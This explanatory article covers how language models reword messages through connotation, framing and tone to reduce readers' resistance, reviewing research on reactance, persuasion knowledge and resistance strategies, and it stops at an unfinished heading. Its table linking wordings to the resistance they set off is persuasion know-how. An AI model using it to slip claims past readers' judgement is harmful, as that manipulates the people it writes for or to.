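# How language models choose persuasive wording that avoids resistance, and when this becomes manipulation

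## What it means to word a message so that people do not object

Persuasive wording is the words, emphasis and tone a speaker chooses to win agreement, as distinct from the facts and reasons the speaker offers. Much of it aims to give people less to object to. For example, a politician may say "investment" where an opponent says "spending", and a colleague may write "you might consider" because "you must" would start an argument. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now do this on request, rewording a text in dozens of ways within seconds.

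Suppose a city council is about to vote on a charge for driving into the city centre. A resident who supports the charge drafts a letter to the councillors, finds it too blunt, and asks a chatbot to make it "harder to disagree with". Here is the main part of the letter, with three rewrites a chatbot might offer.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Blunt original | Councillors must vote for the city-centre toll. Drivers will pay £5 each weekday they take a car into the centre, and the council will spend the money on buses. |
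| New connotation | Councillors must vote for the city-centre contribution. Drivers will pay £5 each weekday they take a car into the centre, and the council will invest the money in buses. |
| New frame | Councillors must vote for the city-centre toll. Each weekday, the council will have £5 to spend on buses for every driver who takes a car into the centre, and those drivers will pay it. |
| New tone | I hope councillors will vote for the city-centre toll, though I can see why some might hesitate. Drivers would pay £5 each weekday they take a car into the centre, and the council would spend the money on buses. |

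Councils already receive letters like these. The RTPI, the professional body for British town planners, reports that a growing number of people use generative AI to draft planning objections, and that some companies sell this as a service. Dan Peters, in the local-government magazine The MJ, describes an AI-driven campaign that produced at least 1,588 objections to a single planning application in Manchester. Researchers have set models much the same task as the resident did. *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* (2026) includes a prompt that instructs a model to rewrite a passage for "stronger persuasive effect" while keeping its exact meaning. The task is possible only if new wording can make a passage more persuasive without changing what it means.

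### What is said and how it is said

The literal meaning of a sentence is what would have to be so for the sentence to be true. All four versions of the letter agree on who pays, how much, on which days and for what. If the council in fact plans to spend the money on roads, all four are wrong for the same reason. The new-tone version also says that some councillors might hesitate, but that remark shows the writer's attitude and adds nothing about the charge.

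Connotation is the set of feelings and associations that a word carries beyond what it literally refers to. "Toll" brings to mind barriers, queues and paying for permission to pass. "Contribution" suggests a shared effort, and "invest" hints at a return where "spend" suggests money gone. The rewrite changes those words and leaves the grammar alone. Even so, it runs close to the edge of what counts as the same claim, because a hurried reader could take a "contribution" for something voluntary, and only "will pay" corrects the impression. (Pairs such as "firm" and "pig-headed", which describe one trait with opposite emotional colour, are examples of emotive conjugation.)

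Framing means presenting a matter so that some of its aspects, or one of several equivalent descriptions, guide people's judgement. The new-frame letter keeps the words "toll" and "must", but it puts the bus money first and the drivers' cost last, so the reader starts by considering bus funding.

A single name can serve both purposes, which makes the two ideas hard to separate in practice. Stockholm introduced a charge for driving into its inner city in 2006, and Eliasson (2014), in *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome*, argued that voters with no settled view of something new borrow their view of something familiar. The name "road toll" may make them think of tolls and taxes, which they dislike, while "environmental charge" may make them think of protecting the environment, which around 90% of people surveyed in Stockholm, Helsinki and Lyon wanted their government to put more resources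 into.

The same city's experience suggests that a better name is not enough. Before the 2002 election, Stockholm's mayor promised that there would be no "road tolls". The city then got a "congestion charging trial", and the broken promise made an unpopular measure even more unpopular. Opinion turned only after the trial began and traffic into the centre fell by about 22%. Over the following years, the public went from two-thirds against the charge to more than two-thirds in favour. Eliasson attributes the shift partly to reframing, since changes in self-interest and in beliefs about the charge's effects explain only a small part of it. This is plausible, but nobody randomly assigned Stockholmers to hear one name or the other, so it remains unknown how much of the shift was due to wording.

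### Putting a number on persuasion

*Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey by Noels, Rogiers and colleagues of experiments made public between January 2022 and October 2025, defines persuasion as any deliberate attempt to shift someone's beliefs, feelings or behaviour towards a chosen end. This includes attempts that fail. To find out whether a message changed opinions, researchers measure its persuasive effect, which is the difference in average opinion between people who received it and a comparison group who did not.

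Suppose researchers recruit 1,000 residents and randomly pick 500 to read the new-tone letter. The other 500 read an unrelated text. Everyone then rates their support for the charge from 0 to 100. The letter's readers average 58 and the comparison group averages 50, so the effect is 8 points.

The comparison group matters because opinions also change for reasons unrelated to the letter. Suppose both groups started at 53, and a week of bad headlines about the charge lowered everyone's score by 3 points. If the researchers compared only the letter's readers before and after, they would see a rise of 5 points and underestimate the letter's effect, which was 8. That average of 8 could mean that every reader moved by 8 points, or that one in five moved by 40 and the rest not at all.

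Eight points would be a good result for a single short message. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments of this kind with 4,829 Americans in late 2022, using messages from the early models GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Relative to a comparison group who read a neutral text, support rose by 3.6 points for a smoking ban, 1.8 for an assault weapons ban and 3.2 across four other policies. Those models are now several generations old, so the figures give a sense of scale but are little guide to what current models can do. In one experiment that Noels and colleagues describe, 43.5% of people who had read a propaganda article written by GPT-3 agreed with its thesis, against 24.4% of people who had read no article. That gap of 19 percentage points is a difference in the share of people who agree, so it cannot be compared with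 points on an opinion scale.

Each of these numbers compares a message with no message, so it combines the effects of facts, reasons and wording. Suppose a further group, added to the 1,000 residents in the example, read the blunt original. If they average 57, the blunt letter adds 7 points and the gentler tone adds 1 more. A company selling the rewrite could truthfully advertise an 8-point effect, although nearly all of it came from what the letter says about the toll and the buses. Isolating the effect of wording requires comparing two versions of the same claim. PsyPost (2026) reports on an experiment that tried to hold the claims steady while changing how an AI system presented them. In one condition, the system asked reflective questions instead of arguing. The researchers checked by machine that the core arguments matched across groups. Attitudes moved by roughly 2.5 to 4 percentage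 points in all groups, which suggests that much of the movement came from what the groups had in common.

### Liked more, contested less, or believed

The resident's phrase "harder to disagree with" could mean that readers like the letter more, that they object to it less, or that more of them end up supporting the charge. Researchers measure these outcomes differently. They ask readers to rate the text, examine their replies, and compare their opinions with those of people who never read it.

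Liking is the easiest to measure and the easiest to mistake for the others. Noels and colleagues class ratings of how convincing a message seems as a proxy, which is a useful hint but doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind. Bai and colleagues likewise note that people who think well of a message are often the people it persuades, yet making a message more likeable need not make it more persuasive. Suppose three residents read the blunt original, rate it 40, 50 and 60 out of 100, and move 4, 5 and 6 points towards the charge. Three others read the new-connotation letter, rate it 50, 60 and 70, and move 3, 4 and 5 points. Within each group, the people who liked their letter more also moved more, and the link holds, more weakly, across all six. But the letter with the higher average rating (60 against 50) produced the smaller average movement (4 against 5), so choosing by ratings would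 mean choosing the less persuasive letter.

People can also object less without changing their opinions. The clearest evidence comes from *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate* (Heide-Jørgensen, Eady and Rasmussen, 2025). More than 3,000 people in the United States and Britain stated a political position that mattered to them, and GPT-4 immediately wrote a counterargument. The researchers randomly varied whether the counterargument used evidence or emotion, whether it was respectful or disrespectful, whether it showed openness to compromise, and whether the imagined opponent named a party. Participants then wrote a reply. The researchers counted a reply as high-quality if it was respectful, contained no partisan attack, and either gave a properly reasoned justification or showed willingness to compromise. When all four features were set favourably, the estimated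 chance of a high-quality reply rose from 24% to 47%. Evidence and respect also made people say they were more open to other views on the issue.

Participants' positions did not change, and neither did their certainty. In the University of Copenhagen's *How we can improve online political debates* (2025), Rasmussen said, "We see no signs that people change their minds". Two features of the design limit how widely the findings apply. Participants chose the issue themselves, so the researchers were challenging views that people held strongly, and a councillor with no firm opinion about tolls might be easier to persuade. A high-quality reply can also still be a firm "no". Hostility fell in this experiment, but it is only one part of what people mean by objecting.

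A reader who isn't convinced by a courteous letter may still not object to it, because replying takes effort and could seem churlish, whereas answering a rude letter feels justified. A councillor who reads "I can see why some might hesitate" may not reply, but vote against the toll anyway. A reader may also object and later be persuaded. Another councillor might bristle at "must" and send an irritable reply, then change her mind a week later because of the argument about bus money. In the Heide-Jørgensen experiment, disrespectful counterarguments drew worse replies, but the researchers found no sign that they were less persuasive.

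Sometimes a message both makes a better impression and persuades more. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) compared paragraphs that British adults had written about politics with AI-written versions of the same people's opinions. Readers who did not know which paragraphs were AI-written found the AI versions clearer and their supposed authors friendlier. In a later experiment, the AI versions also shifted readers' opinions 1.41 points more than the human ones did. This advantage disappeared where the AI had done little to change how the writer came across. But readers also found the AI paragraphs far more informative, and in many cases the model had worked from bullet points or only an agreement score, so it was adding content as well as changing the wording.

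Reducing objections through wording raises a concern that reducing them with a better argument does not. Readers of the toll letter have reason to complain if they object less because the word "contribution" kept them from noticing that drivers must pay, but not if they object less because they understand the letter better. As a working definition, manipulation is influence that works by evading or exploiting a person's judgement rather than informing it, though philosophers disagree about exactly what counts as manipulation.

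### From rhetoric to message testing to models

People have long chosen their words to avoid objections. In the *Rhetoric*, written in the fourth century BC, Aristotle treated style separately from argument and noted that the pirates of his day called themselves "purveyors". For most of the time since then, speakers have judged wording by intuition. American political campaigns added focus groups, and twentieth-century psychologists began to run controlled experiments on what makes a message persuasive.

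Over roughly the past decade, campaigns have started running their own randomised tests. In *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) obtained the complete archive of one testing company, Swayable, for the 2018 and 2020 American elections: 146 experiments on 617 advertisements, with over 500,000 respondents. Because the archive was complete, nobody could hold back disappointing results. The average advertisement shifted stated vote choice by 2.3 percentage points in the 2018 contests below presidential level, by 1.2 in the equivalent 2020 contests, and by 0.8 in the 2020 presidential race. Many advertisements were 50% more or less persuasive than average, so campaigns benefited from finding their better ones. The researchers' simulations suggest that spending more than a tenth of a media budget on testing could be worthwhile.

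Hewitt and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which advertisements those would be. They coded each one for features that scholars and consultants believe matter, such as negative tone, new facts, appeals to anger or enthusiasm, and "pushiness", meaning how bluntly an advertisement tells viewers what to think. The features explained little of the variation in the advertisements' effects, and those that seemed to work in 2018 often failed in 2020. Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024) describes a study in which campaign staff, pollsters and advocates predicted the effects of 172 messages on 21 issues no better than members of the public did.

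Language models removed the other constraint, the labour of writing the versions. Bai and colleagues note that campaigns can now produce persuasive messages quickly, cheaply and at massive scale. Their experiments also suggest that human selection adds little. In two of the studies, some participants read a message that an earlier participant had picked as the best of five from the model. When the researchers pooled the two studies, the hand-picked messages did about one point better than unselected ones, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. The resident with fifty versions of the toll letter is therefore in much the same position as a campaign with many untested advertisements. Both can produce another version with almost no effort, but to know which one will meet least resistance, they need either a test or a sound account of why people resist.

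## The ways people resist persuasion

Psychologists, marketing researchers and political scientists have mostly studied resistance to persuasion separately. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* (Fransen, Smit and Verlegh, 2015) combines their findings into one framework, with four groups of resistance strategies and three motives for using them. Resistance here means what a person does, deliberately or not, to keep an attitude or behaviour unchanged when someone tries to change it. Messages also fail for other reasons. For example, a councillor who skims the toll letter between meetings and takes nothing in has not resisted it, and gentler wording would make no difference.

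### Four groups of strategies

Avoidance is the most passive way to resist. People leave the room during advertisements, switch channels, or stay and pay no attention. Web users skip over banner advertisements, and some shoppers cross the street to escape a salesperson. Readers of political news tend to pick articles whose headlines match their views, and people with stronger views do this more. A councillor who opposes road charges may delete an email after seeing the subject line "Please support the toll".

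Contesting means attacking the message, its sender or its methods. Counterarguing is thinking of reasons against a message while receiving it. For example, the councillor reads the line about bus funding and thinks that the buses already run half empty. Source derogation is rejecting a message by doubting the sender's honesty or competence. She might think that the resident doesn't own a car and would never pay the charge. Doubting the sender takes less effort than counterarguing, because she has only the sender to judge. She might also object to the method, and decide that the word "contribution" was chosen to make a tax sound better.

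Biased processing is harder to spot because the person takes in the information but limits what they conclude from it. When committed supporters of Bill Clinton heard about the Lewinsky affair, they began to give less weight to honesty and morality in a politician and more to intelligence and strong leadership. A loyal customer who hears that a phone has poor reception thinks less of its reception only, while a less loyal customer also starts to doubt its design and durability. Optimism bias is another form of biased processing, as when a smoker accepts that smoking causes lung cancer but adds that the disease doesn't run in their family.

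People who use empowerment strategies strengthen their own position rather than contest the message. A supporter of abortion rights who hears a pro-life speech can go over her own reasons without answering any of the speaker's (attitude bolstering). She can also think of friends who agree with her (social validation) or remind herself that nothing will change her mind (self-assertion).

Only some resistance looks like objecting, and there is a hint that people switch between strategies. Clinton's supporters shifted their priorities most when the facts of the affair became harder to refute, which would fit with people looking for another way to keep their opinion when they can't dispute a message. If that holds generally, wording that heads off counterarguments may hide some of the resistance without reducing it.

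The framework also has a gap that matters for connotation. Lewinski, Fransen and Tan (2016), in *Embodied Resistance to Persuasion in Advertising*, pointed out that none of these strategies deals with resisting pleasant feelings, although about 40% of advertising is meant to amuse. They suggest that viewers can resist a funny advertisement by refusing to smile at it. It is less clear how a reader could resist a pleasant word in a letter.

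### Three motives

People may resist persuasion because they feel a message threatens their freedom, are reluctant to change, or worry about being deceived. They are often reluctant to change because they want to be consistent. A councillor who campaigned against a toll last year would have to explain herself if she voted for it now, however politely a resident asked her to.

Fransen and colleagues propose that each motive makes particular strategies more likely. Someone who feels a threat to her freedom is likely to contest the message and strengthen her own position. Someone reluctant to change is also likely to strengthen her position, or to process the message in a biased way. Concern about deception should lead to contesting, because the person looks for signs that the message is false or the sender unreliable. Any of these motives can lead to avoidance, provided the person expects the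 persuasion attempt.

The proposals are more detailed for threats to freedom. If a message puts pressure on a particular opinion, the person is expected to bolster that opinion or think of others who share it. If the message presses her to take a position when she would rather stay undecided, she is expected to rely on her general self-confidence.

Fransen and colleagues proposed these links but knew of no research that had tested how different motives relate to different strategies. They found only one study of how likely people were to use each of several strategies in a given situation, and they supported each link with examples from work on a single motive or a single strategy. The links also overlap, so a writer cannot always tell from a hostile reply why the reader resisted. A councillor who attacks the toll letter may have felt ordered about or suspected a trick, and softer phrasing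 could help in the first case but do harm in the second.

### Reactance

Reactance is the anger and counterarguing that arise when a message seems to threaten the reader's freedom to choose. The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed the theory in 1966, and *Threat to Freedom and the Detrimental Effect of Avoidance Goal Frames* (Niesta Kayser, Graupmann and colleagues, 2016) describes how it works.

Reactance starts when a person believes she is free to do something, and to decide how and when, and a message threatens that freedom by imposing a choice or forbidding one. She gets angry, thinks of arguments against the message, and tries to restore the freedom. She may do what the message forbade, refuse to do what it demanded, or become hostile toward the person who made the demand. Sometimes she ends up further from the message's position than she began, which researchers call a boomerang effect.

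People can resist a message even when they agree with it. Niesta Kayser and colleagues give the example of Amy, who tells her friend Rachel "you must come with me" to see a band they both love. Rachel wants to go but may still bristle, partly because of how Amy asked. Amy could have worded the same invitation differently.

Some researchers have treated reactance as an emotion, others as a pattern of thought. Fransen and colleagues favour the view that anger and counterarguing are intertwined parts of one response, and they report that later experiments and a meta-analysis of 20 reactance studies confirmed it. This is good support for their description of reactance, but it doesn't show how much a threatening phrase reduces persuasion.

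The best-known trigger of reactance is controlling language, wording that presses the reader towards one choice. Fransen and colleagues cite imperatives, "you must", and dogmatic phrases such as "No other conclusion makes any sense". In research on environmental messages, imperatives sometimes reduced compliance among people who gave the issue little importance. Guilt appeals can also cause anger. Readers differ in how easily they take offence, and several studies have found more reactance in younger people than in older ones. Suggestions and indirect requests should feel less threatening, and researchers have tested such phrasing directly.

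Niesta Kayser and colleagues tested two wordings of what was effectively the same instruction. Students counted how often a letter appeared in a grid, using whichever of four search strategies they liked. Before a second round, some read that they "must choose a different strategy" and others that they "must not choose the same strategy". The "must not" group reported more reactance, which led to worse counting. The analysis included only 53 students, so the result needs larger follow-ups.

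In a further experiment, students judged a proposed change to their degree programme. The researchers varied whether the change restricted the students and whether the message described something to achieve or something to avoid. When the message contained a restriction and described something to avoid, students resisted most, agreed least with the change and thought worst of the person proposing it. Reactance explained the effect of the wording on agreement only when there was a restriction. This suggests that negative phrasing makes an existing threat feel worse, and that it is less risky when the writer demands nothing.

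### Persuasion knowledge

Readers also use persuasion knowledge, their beliefs about how others try to influence them, to spot and discount such attempts. Most people know, for instance, that advertisers use puppies and babies to stir emotions. Marian Friestad and Peter Wright, who proposed the idea in 1994, argued that detecting a tactic changes what the message means to the recipient.

For example, a councillor who reads past the word "contribution" in the toll letter takes it as information about the charge. If she stops to ask why the writer avoided "toll", the writer will seem to expect people to dislike the charge and to be hiding something. She may then reread "invest" with the same suspicion, and the letter could persuade her less than the blunt original, which gave her no such reason to doubt the writer.

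Suspicion can spread beyond the message that caused it. Fransen and colleagues describe research in which exposure to deceptive advertising made people sceptical of unrelated advertisements from other companies. A message can raise suspicion if, for example, it names the sponsor late, compares products incompletely, or pushes people towards a choice that benefits the persuader more than them. People can use persuasion knowledge automatically, without noticing. Even young children have some, and people acquire more with age and exposure to marketing.

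A message whose purpose is hidden can avoid provoking resistance. People counterargue less with stories than with open arguments because the intent to persuade is less clear. Stories can lose this advantage if the writer adds an explicit appeal at the end. Warning people that someone will try to persuade them encourages counterarguing, especially if they have time to prepare. Some safeguards against misuse rely on this effect.

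Wording that reduces reactance can therefore increase suspicion. Removing "must" from the toll letter makes it less of an order, but if the resident replaces it with three sentences praising the councillors' wisdom, they may well wonder what she wants.

### Resistance in real conversations

In much of this research, people report how they resist, or researchers infer it from their later opinions. Dutt, Sinha and colleagues (2021), in *RESPER*, studied what people write while someone is trying to persuade them. They used 530 online conversations in which one paid participant asked another to donate part of their earnings to the charity Save the Children, and 800 simulated haggling sessions between buyers and sellers. The persuaders were human and had no script.

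The researchers adapted the Fransen framework to dialogue. They replaced avoidance with hesitance, since the participants couldn't easily walk away, and merged attitude bolstering and biased processing into "personal choice". They dropped social validation because each conversation involved only two strangers. They also added requests for information, which may be a mild way of contesting, and self-pity, which means giving personal reasons that invite sympathy. After practising until they agreed well, they labelled each message with one of the seven strategies or with none.

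The table covers the people who received the charity request. The coefficients come from a logistic regression, a statistical model that relates how often a person used each strategy to whether they refused to donate. A positive coefficient means that people who used the strategy more often were more likely to refuse.

| Strategy | Example | Share of messages | Coefficient for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
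| Self-assertion | "Not today" | 0.9% | 0.84 (significant) |
| Hesitance | "I might have to wait until my check arrives" | 1.8% | 0.34 |
| Information inquiry | "What percentage of the money goes to the children?" | 7.2% | 0.18 (significant) |
| Personal choice | "I prefer to volunteer my time" | 2.5% | 0.15 |
| Self-pity | "I have my own children" | 1.6% | 0.10 |
| Source derogation | "My money probably won't go to the right place" | 2.2% | 0.04 |
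| Counterargument | "There are other people who are richer" | 2.3% | −0.01 |

About 82% of messages contained no resistance. The recipients didn't know that a request was coming, and many were happy to give. If the model used simple counts, the coefficient of 0.84 means that each extra self-assertion multiplied the odds of refusal by about 2.3. But a self-assertion such as "Not today" is itself a refusal and hardly a separate cause of one, so this link is less impressive than it sounds.

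People who made counterarguments were no more likely to refuse than people who didn't. Counterarguments were rare, so this estimate is rough, but it fits the idea that open objection is a poor predictor of what someone will finally do. People who asked questions about the charity, though, were more likely to refuse. Dutt and colleagues suggest that they were checking whether the charity was legitimate and also gathering reasons they could use to refuse politely. Alternatively, people who already intended to refuse may have asked more questions. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

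The pattern was different in haggling. Dutt and colleagues scored each sale by how far the price was above the buyer's target, as a share of the gap between that target and the listed price. If a sofa is listed at $100 and the buyer hopes to pay $60, a price of $80 scores 20/40, or 0.5. They counted a sale as a success for the seller if its score was above the median. Buyers who flatly asserted themselves tended to get lower prices, and buyers who hesitated tended to pay more. Sellers who gave counterarguments did better. The same strategy can therefore go with different outcomes in a request for money and in a negotiation, and neither setting closely resembles a political argument.

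Dutt and colleagues also tried to predict donations from the order in which people used their strategies. The recipients' resisting strategies predicted the outcome slightly better than the persuaders' tactics, with accuracy scores of 0.62 and 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. Using both raised the score to 0.65. The differences are small, but they suggest that a persuader can learn at least as much from the other person's responses as from the tactics used. Unlike a letter writer, who has to guess those responses, a chatbot receives them during the conversation.

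### Do people argue with machines in the same way?

People may resist persuasion less when they believe they are talking to a machine. Geoff Tomaino, a marketing researcher at the University of Florida, and S. Jung tested this in experiments published in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) explains that participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some participants that their partner was an AI chatbot and others that it was another participant. A language model wrote all the replies, following instructions to argue against each participant's view.

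Participants who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more. They openly disagreed less often, used fewer negations and fewer words like "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own position. Tomaino's explanation is that people find it satisfying to change someone's mind, so they put less effort into arguing with an opponent they think cannot change. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than people, and many described its positions as hard-coded. Arguing helps people resist persuasion because it makes them think of new reasons for what they already believe, and people who don't argue lose that protection.

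Three variations support this explanation. Tomaino reports that the AI's advantage shrank when the researchers told participants that it could be persuaded, and also when they gave participants the goal of persuading their partner. The advantage disappeared when participants received a message they couldn't answer. Greater trust in AI wouldn't obviously explain that disappearance. Tomaino gives the direction of these differences but not their size, so we can't tell how much the reluctance to argue matters in practice. Also, few people have much at stake in a question about exercise times.

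*Negotiating Dissatisfactory Outcomes* (Huang, Suri and Sénécal, 2025) reports three experiments on people who had received an unfavourable decision from an AI system or a human, and likewise concludes that consumers think of AI as a poor target for persuasion. The magazine Reason reports that in a debate experiment with 900 Americans (described in FBK Magazine, 2025), participants who believed their opponent was an AI moved further towards its position, perhaps because losing to a machine hurts the ego less. But participants decided for themselves whether they were facing an AI, so some may have been persuaded first and then preferred to think that a machine had done it.

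A test on conspiracy theories gives a different impression. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* is a preregistered experiment with 955 people, meaning its plans were fixed in advance. According to PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, GPT-4o used facts and evidence over two rounds to argue against a belief each participant had described. Some participants were told they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an "expert", whom many took to be human. The paper's full title indicates that the conversations worked even when people perceived the AI as human. *Chatbots Reduce Health-Related Conspiracy Beliefs* goes further, stating in its subtitle that chatbots do this "Not Because of but Despite Being Perceived as AI".

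These results may be compatible with Tomaino's. The human partner in his study was an ordinary participant, whom people might hope to persuade. Experts are also hard to persuade, so people may see as little point in arguing with them as with a machine. Facts may also matter more when people judge whether a conspiracy happened than when they choose a time to jog. Researchers could test this by comparing an AI, an expert and an ordinary person on both kinds of topic.

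People who argue less with a message don't always think better of its source. Lu and Tormala of Stanford found that people were more receptive to opposing political views when they thought an AI had written them, and saw the other side as a little more reasonable, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* But source derogation evidently occurs with machines too. University of Michigan researchers found that people turn against chatbots that disagree with them on social issues, according to Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?* (2026).

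Reluctance to argue also doesn't fully explain why models persuade so well. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) traced AI's advantage over skilled human persuaders mainly to how much information it could use and how quickly.

Tomaino's findings may also explain why people in the Heide-Jørgensen experiment wrote better replies without changing their minds. People rehearse their own case when they write a well-reasoned reply, so courtesy may have made them less hostile without making them argue any less.

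### Which wording sets off which resistance

People who avoid persuasion mostly do so before reading the text. This is hard to see in experiments, which usually pay people to read a message or talk to a chatbot. The disinformation researcher Ethan Porter told The Spokesman-Review that outside such settings, it will be "very hard to persuade people even to engage with these chatbots". Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, likewise argues that persuasive ability may be harder to turn into real influence than experiments suggest.

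The entries in the table below on counterarguing, source derogation and objections to tactics draw largely on research that Fransen and colleagues review. Those on biased processing and empowerment are inferences from how the strategies work, not tested advice.

| Form of resistance | Wording that could set it off | How much wording can do |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | A headline or subject line that announces an unwelcome view | Very little, beyond the few words people see before deciding whether to read |
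| Counterarguing | "You must", "no other conclusion makes any sense", or an open statement that the writer wants to persuade | A good deal, though a weak claim invites objections in any wording |
| Source derogation | Orders, late disclosure of a sponsor, or a push towards what benefits the sender | Some, but readers also judge the sender's reputation and interests |
| Objecting to the tactic | A conspicuous euphemism, heavy flattery or an incomplete comparison | A great deal, since the wording is what the reader objects to |
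| Reweighting or containing the information | Phrasing that makes agreement look like betraying an earlier commitment | Little, because the resistance comes from the commitment |
| Optimism bias | A general warning that lets readers exempt themselves ("smoking may cause cancer") | Some, if the writer can truthfully make the risk specific to the reader |
| Attitude bolstering and social validation | A direct attack on the reader's present view or on people who share it | Some, but the effect is hard to see because readers may stay silent |
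| Self-assertion | Pressure to commit at once ("decide today") | Some, though much depends on how confident the reader already is |

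## Word choice, connotation and framing

Readers need a claim to argue against. If the toll letter said "it is good that drivers will pay", a sceptical councillor could ask why it is good. Calling the payment a "contribution" expresses much the same approval without a separate statement to dispute, so she has to notice the word before she can object to it.

### Approval and disapproval inside a word

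Bertrand Russell gave the best-known example of emotive conjugation in 1948, on the BBC radio programme *The Brains Trust*: "I am firm, you are obstinate, he is a pig-headed fool." He set the phrases out like the conjugation of a verb. All three people refuse to change their minds, but listeners end up admiring the first and despising the third without learning anything about what either did. Denying a sentence that contains a loaded word doesn't remove the judgment the word expresses. Someone who hears that "the pig-headed mayor kept the toll" and replies "no, he didn't" has disputed what happened to the toll but left the insult unchallenged.

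"Firm", "obstinate" and "pig-headed" may differ in meaning as well as feeling. Dictionaries define "pig-headed" as stupidly obstinate, so a man with good reasons for holding out could be firm, and even obstinate, without being pig-headed. Other words have hardly any friendly equivalents. In Edge's *Russell Conjugation*, the mathematician Eric Weinstein notes that the near-synonyms of "whistle-blower", such as "snitch" and "tattletale", are almost all insults.

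In the 1930s, the American philosopher Charles Stevenson distinguished a word's descriptive meaning, which affects what hearers believe, from its emotive meaning, which affects their attitudes. A speaker can change either one and keep the other. Stevenson wrote that "to choose a definition is to plead a cause", and he called a definition persuasive when it changes a word's descriptive meaning but keeps its emotive meaning. For example, "cultured" ordinarily means widely read and familiar with the arts, but someone might insist that it really means having "imaginative sensitivity". If listeners accept this, they transfer their admiration to a different group of people.

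The reverse technique keeps a word's descriptive meaning but changes how people feel about it. In Casanova's account of his escape from prison in Venice, an informer doesn't deny what spies do, but argues that a spy is just a friend of the state whom only its enemies despise.

The resident could use a persuasive definition in the toll letter by writing that "real freedom to travel means being able to cross the city without a car". Drivers who oppose the charge also appeal to freedom, so the resident would be redefining their word to support the charge. A councillor who accepts the definition concedes a substantial point, because it implies that a charge on driving that pays for buses adds to freedom.

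### Four names for a £5 payment

A reader can check whether two names differ only in the feelings they evoke by asking whether either name could be wrong given the same facts. In the toll example, the facts are that the £5 payment is compulsory and that the money is used for buses.

| Word | Feeling it tends to bring | What it adds to the facts | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | Little, apart from the dislike of any bill | Nothing | Yes |
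| Fee | Routine and mild, as at a swimming pool | Payers get a service or permission in return | Yes, if use of the road counts as a service |
| Tax | Burden, and for some people distrust of government | The state compels the payment without promising the payer anything specific in return | Arguable |
| Fine | Guilt and blame | The driver has broken a rule | No, because driving into the centre is legal |

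"Charge" and "toll" differ almost entirely in connotation. Calling the payment a "fine" would be false, though an opponent might find the tone useful. "Fee" and "tax" are harder to classify because each suggests a different purpose for the payment, and money can depend on which is right. The American embassy in London has long refused to pay the city's congestion charge, arguing that it is a tax, from which diplomats are exempt. Transport for London maintains that it is a charge for a service.

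A chatbot asked to make the letter "sound better" may simply rank all four words by how pleasant they sound. To rewrite the letter honestly, it first needs to rule out the words that would make the letter false.

### One fact described twice, or different facts

Framing also applies to whole sentences. Sahn, Stoker and Lerman distinguish two kinds in *Equivalency Framing of Problems and Policy Solutions*. Equivalence framing states one fact or argument in different but logically equivalent ways. Emphasis framing presents different facts, principles or arguments about the same subject.

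For someone who drives in every weekday, £5 a day comes to about £1,300 a year. Both figures are accurate, but a supporter of the charge will prefer the first and an opponent the second. This is equivalence framing, and it can affect support. In an experiment that Sahn and colleagues describe, people were more supportive of an education programme when its cost was given as $250 a month than as $3,000 a year. If the supporter writes about cleaner air and the opponent about struggling shops, they are using emphasis framing, and a councillor learns something different from each letter. The new-frame letter, which moved the bus money to the front, is closer to equivalence framing because it neither adds nor drops a fact.

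Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the most famous equivalence experiment in 1981. They asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. One group read that programme A would save 200 people, while programme B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of this group, 72% chose A. Another group read that 400 people would die under programme C, while programme D had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% chose C, although C has the same outcome as A, and D is the same gamble as B.

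Tversky and Kahneman explained the reversal with prospect theory, in which losses weigh more heavily than equal gains and people will gamble to avoid a certain loss. Another explanation is that the students reasonably inferred the speaker's opinion from the wording. People tend to describe good results in positive terms and bad ones in negative terms. Sports commentators, for example, mention a strong team's wins and a weak team's losses. A frame can therefore indicate what the speaker thinks of the figure, but it becomes misleading if a model has chosen it only because it persuades.

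Researchers have replicated the disease problem many times. In *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*, the philosopher Knobe (2025) objects to the old habit of grouping such results with priming, the idea that brief exposure to a word or image alters later behaviour. But unlike the toll letter, the disease problem offers a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble.

The experiment by Sahn and colleagues is closer to ordinary political writing. In January 2020, they surveyed 3,510 Americans about schools, drinking water, contaminated fish or access to hospitals. For instance, some read that 80% of Americans live close enough to a hospital to get adequate care in an emergency, while others read that 20% live too far away. Across the four issues, the negative version raised anger by 0.67 points on a seven-point scale and worry by 0.47. The increase in how much priority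 people wanted the government to give the problem was smaller, at 0.28 points. When the researchers analysed each issue separately, the effect on priority was clear only for contaminated fish.

Other participants read the same facts followed by a proposed policy that would either raise the good figure from 80% to 90% or cut the bad one from 20% to 10%. Support for the policy was almost identical either way. A writer who chooses the alarming version of a statistic can therefore expect readers to be more upset, but not necessarily more willing to support the remedy. Equivalence frames have sometimes changed policy choices in the laboratory, however. In one experiment, groups voted for more redistribution when they had to set a minimum income than when they had to set a tax rate, although the mechanism was the same. The difference persisted despite group discussion.

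### Does a new name reverse opinion?

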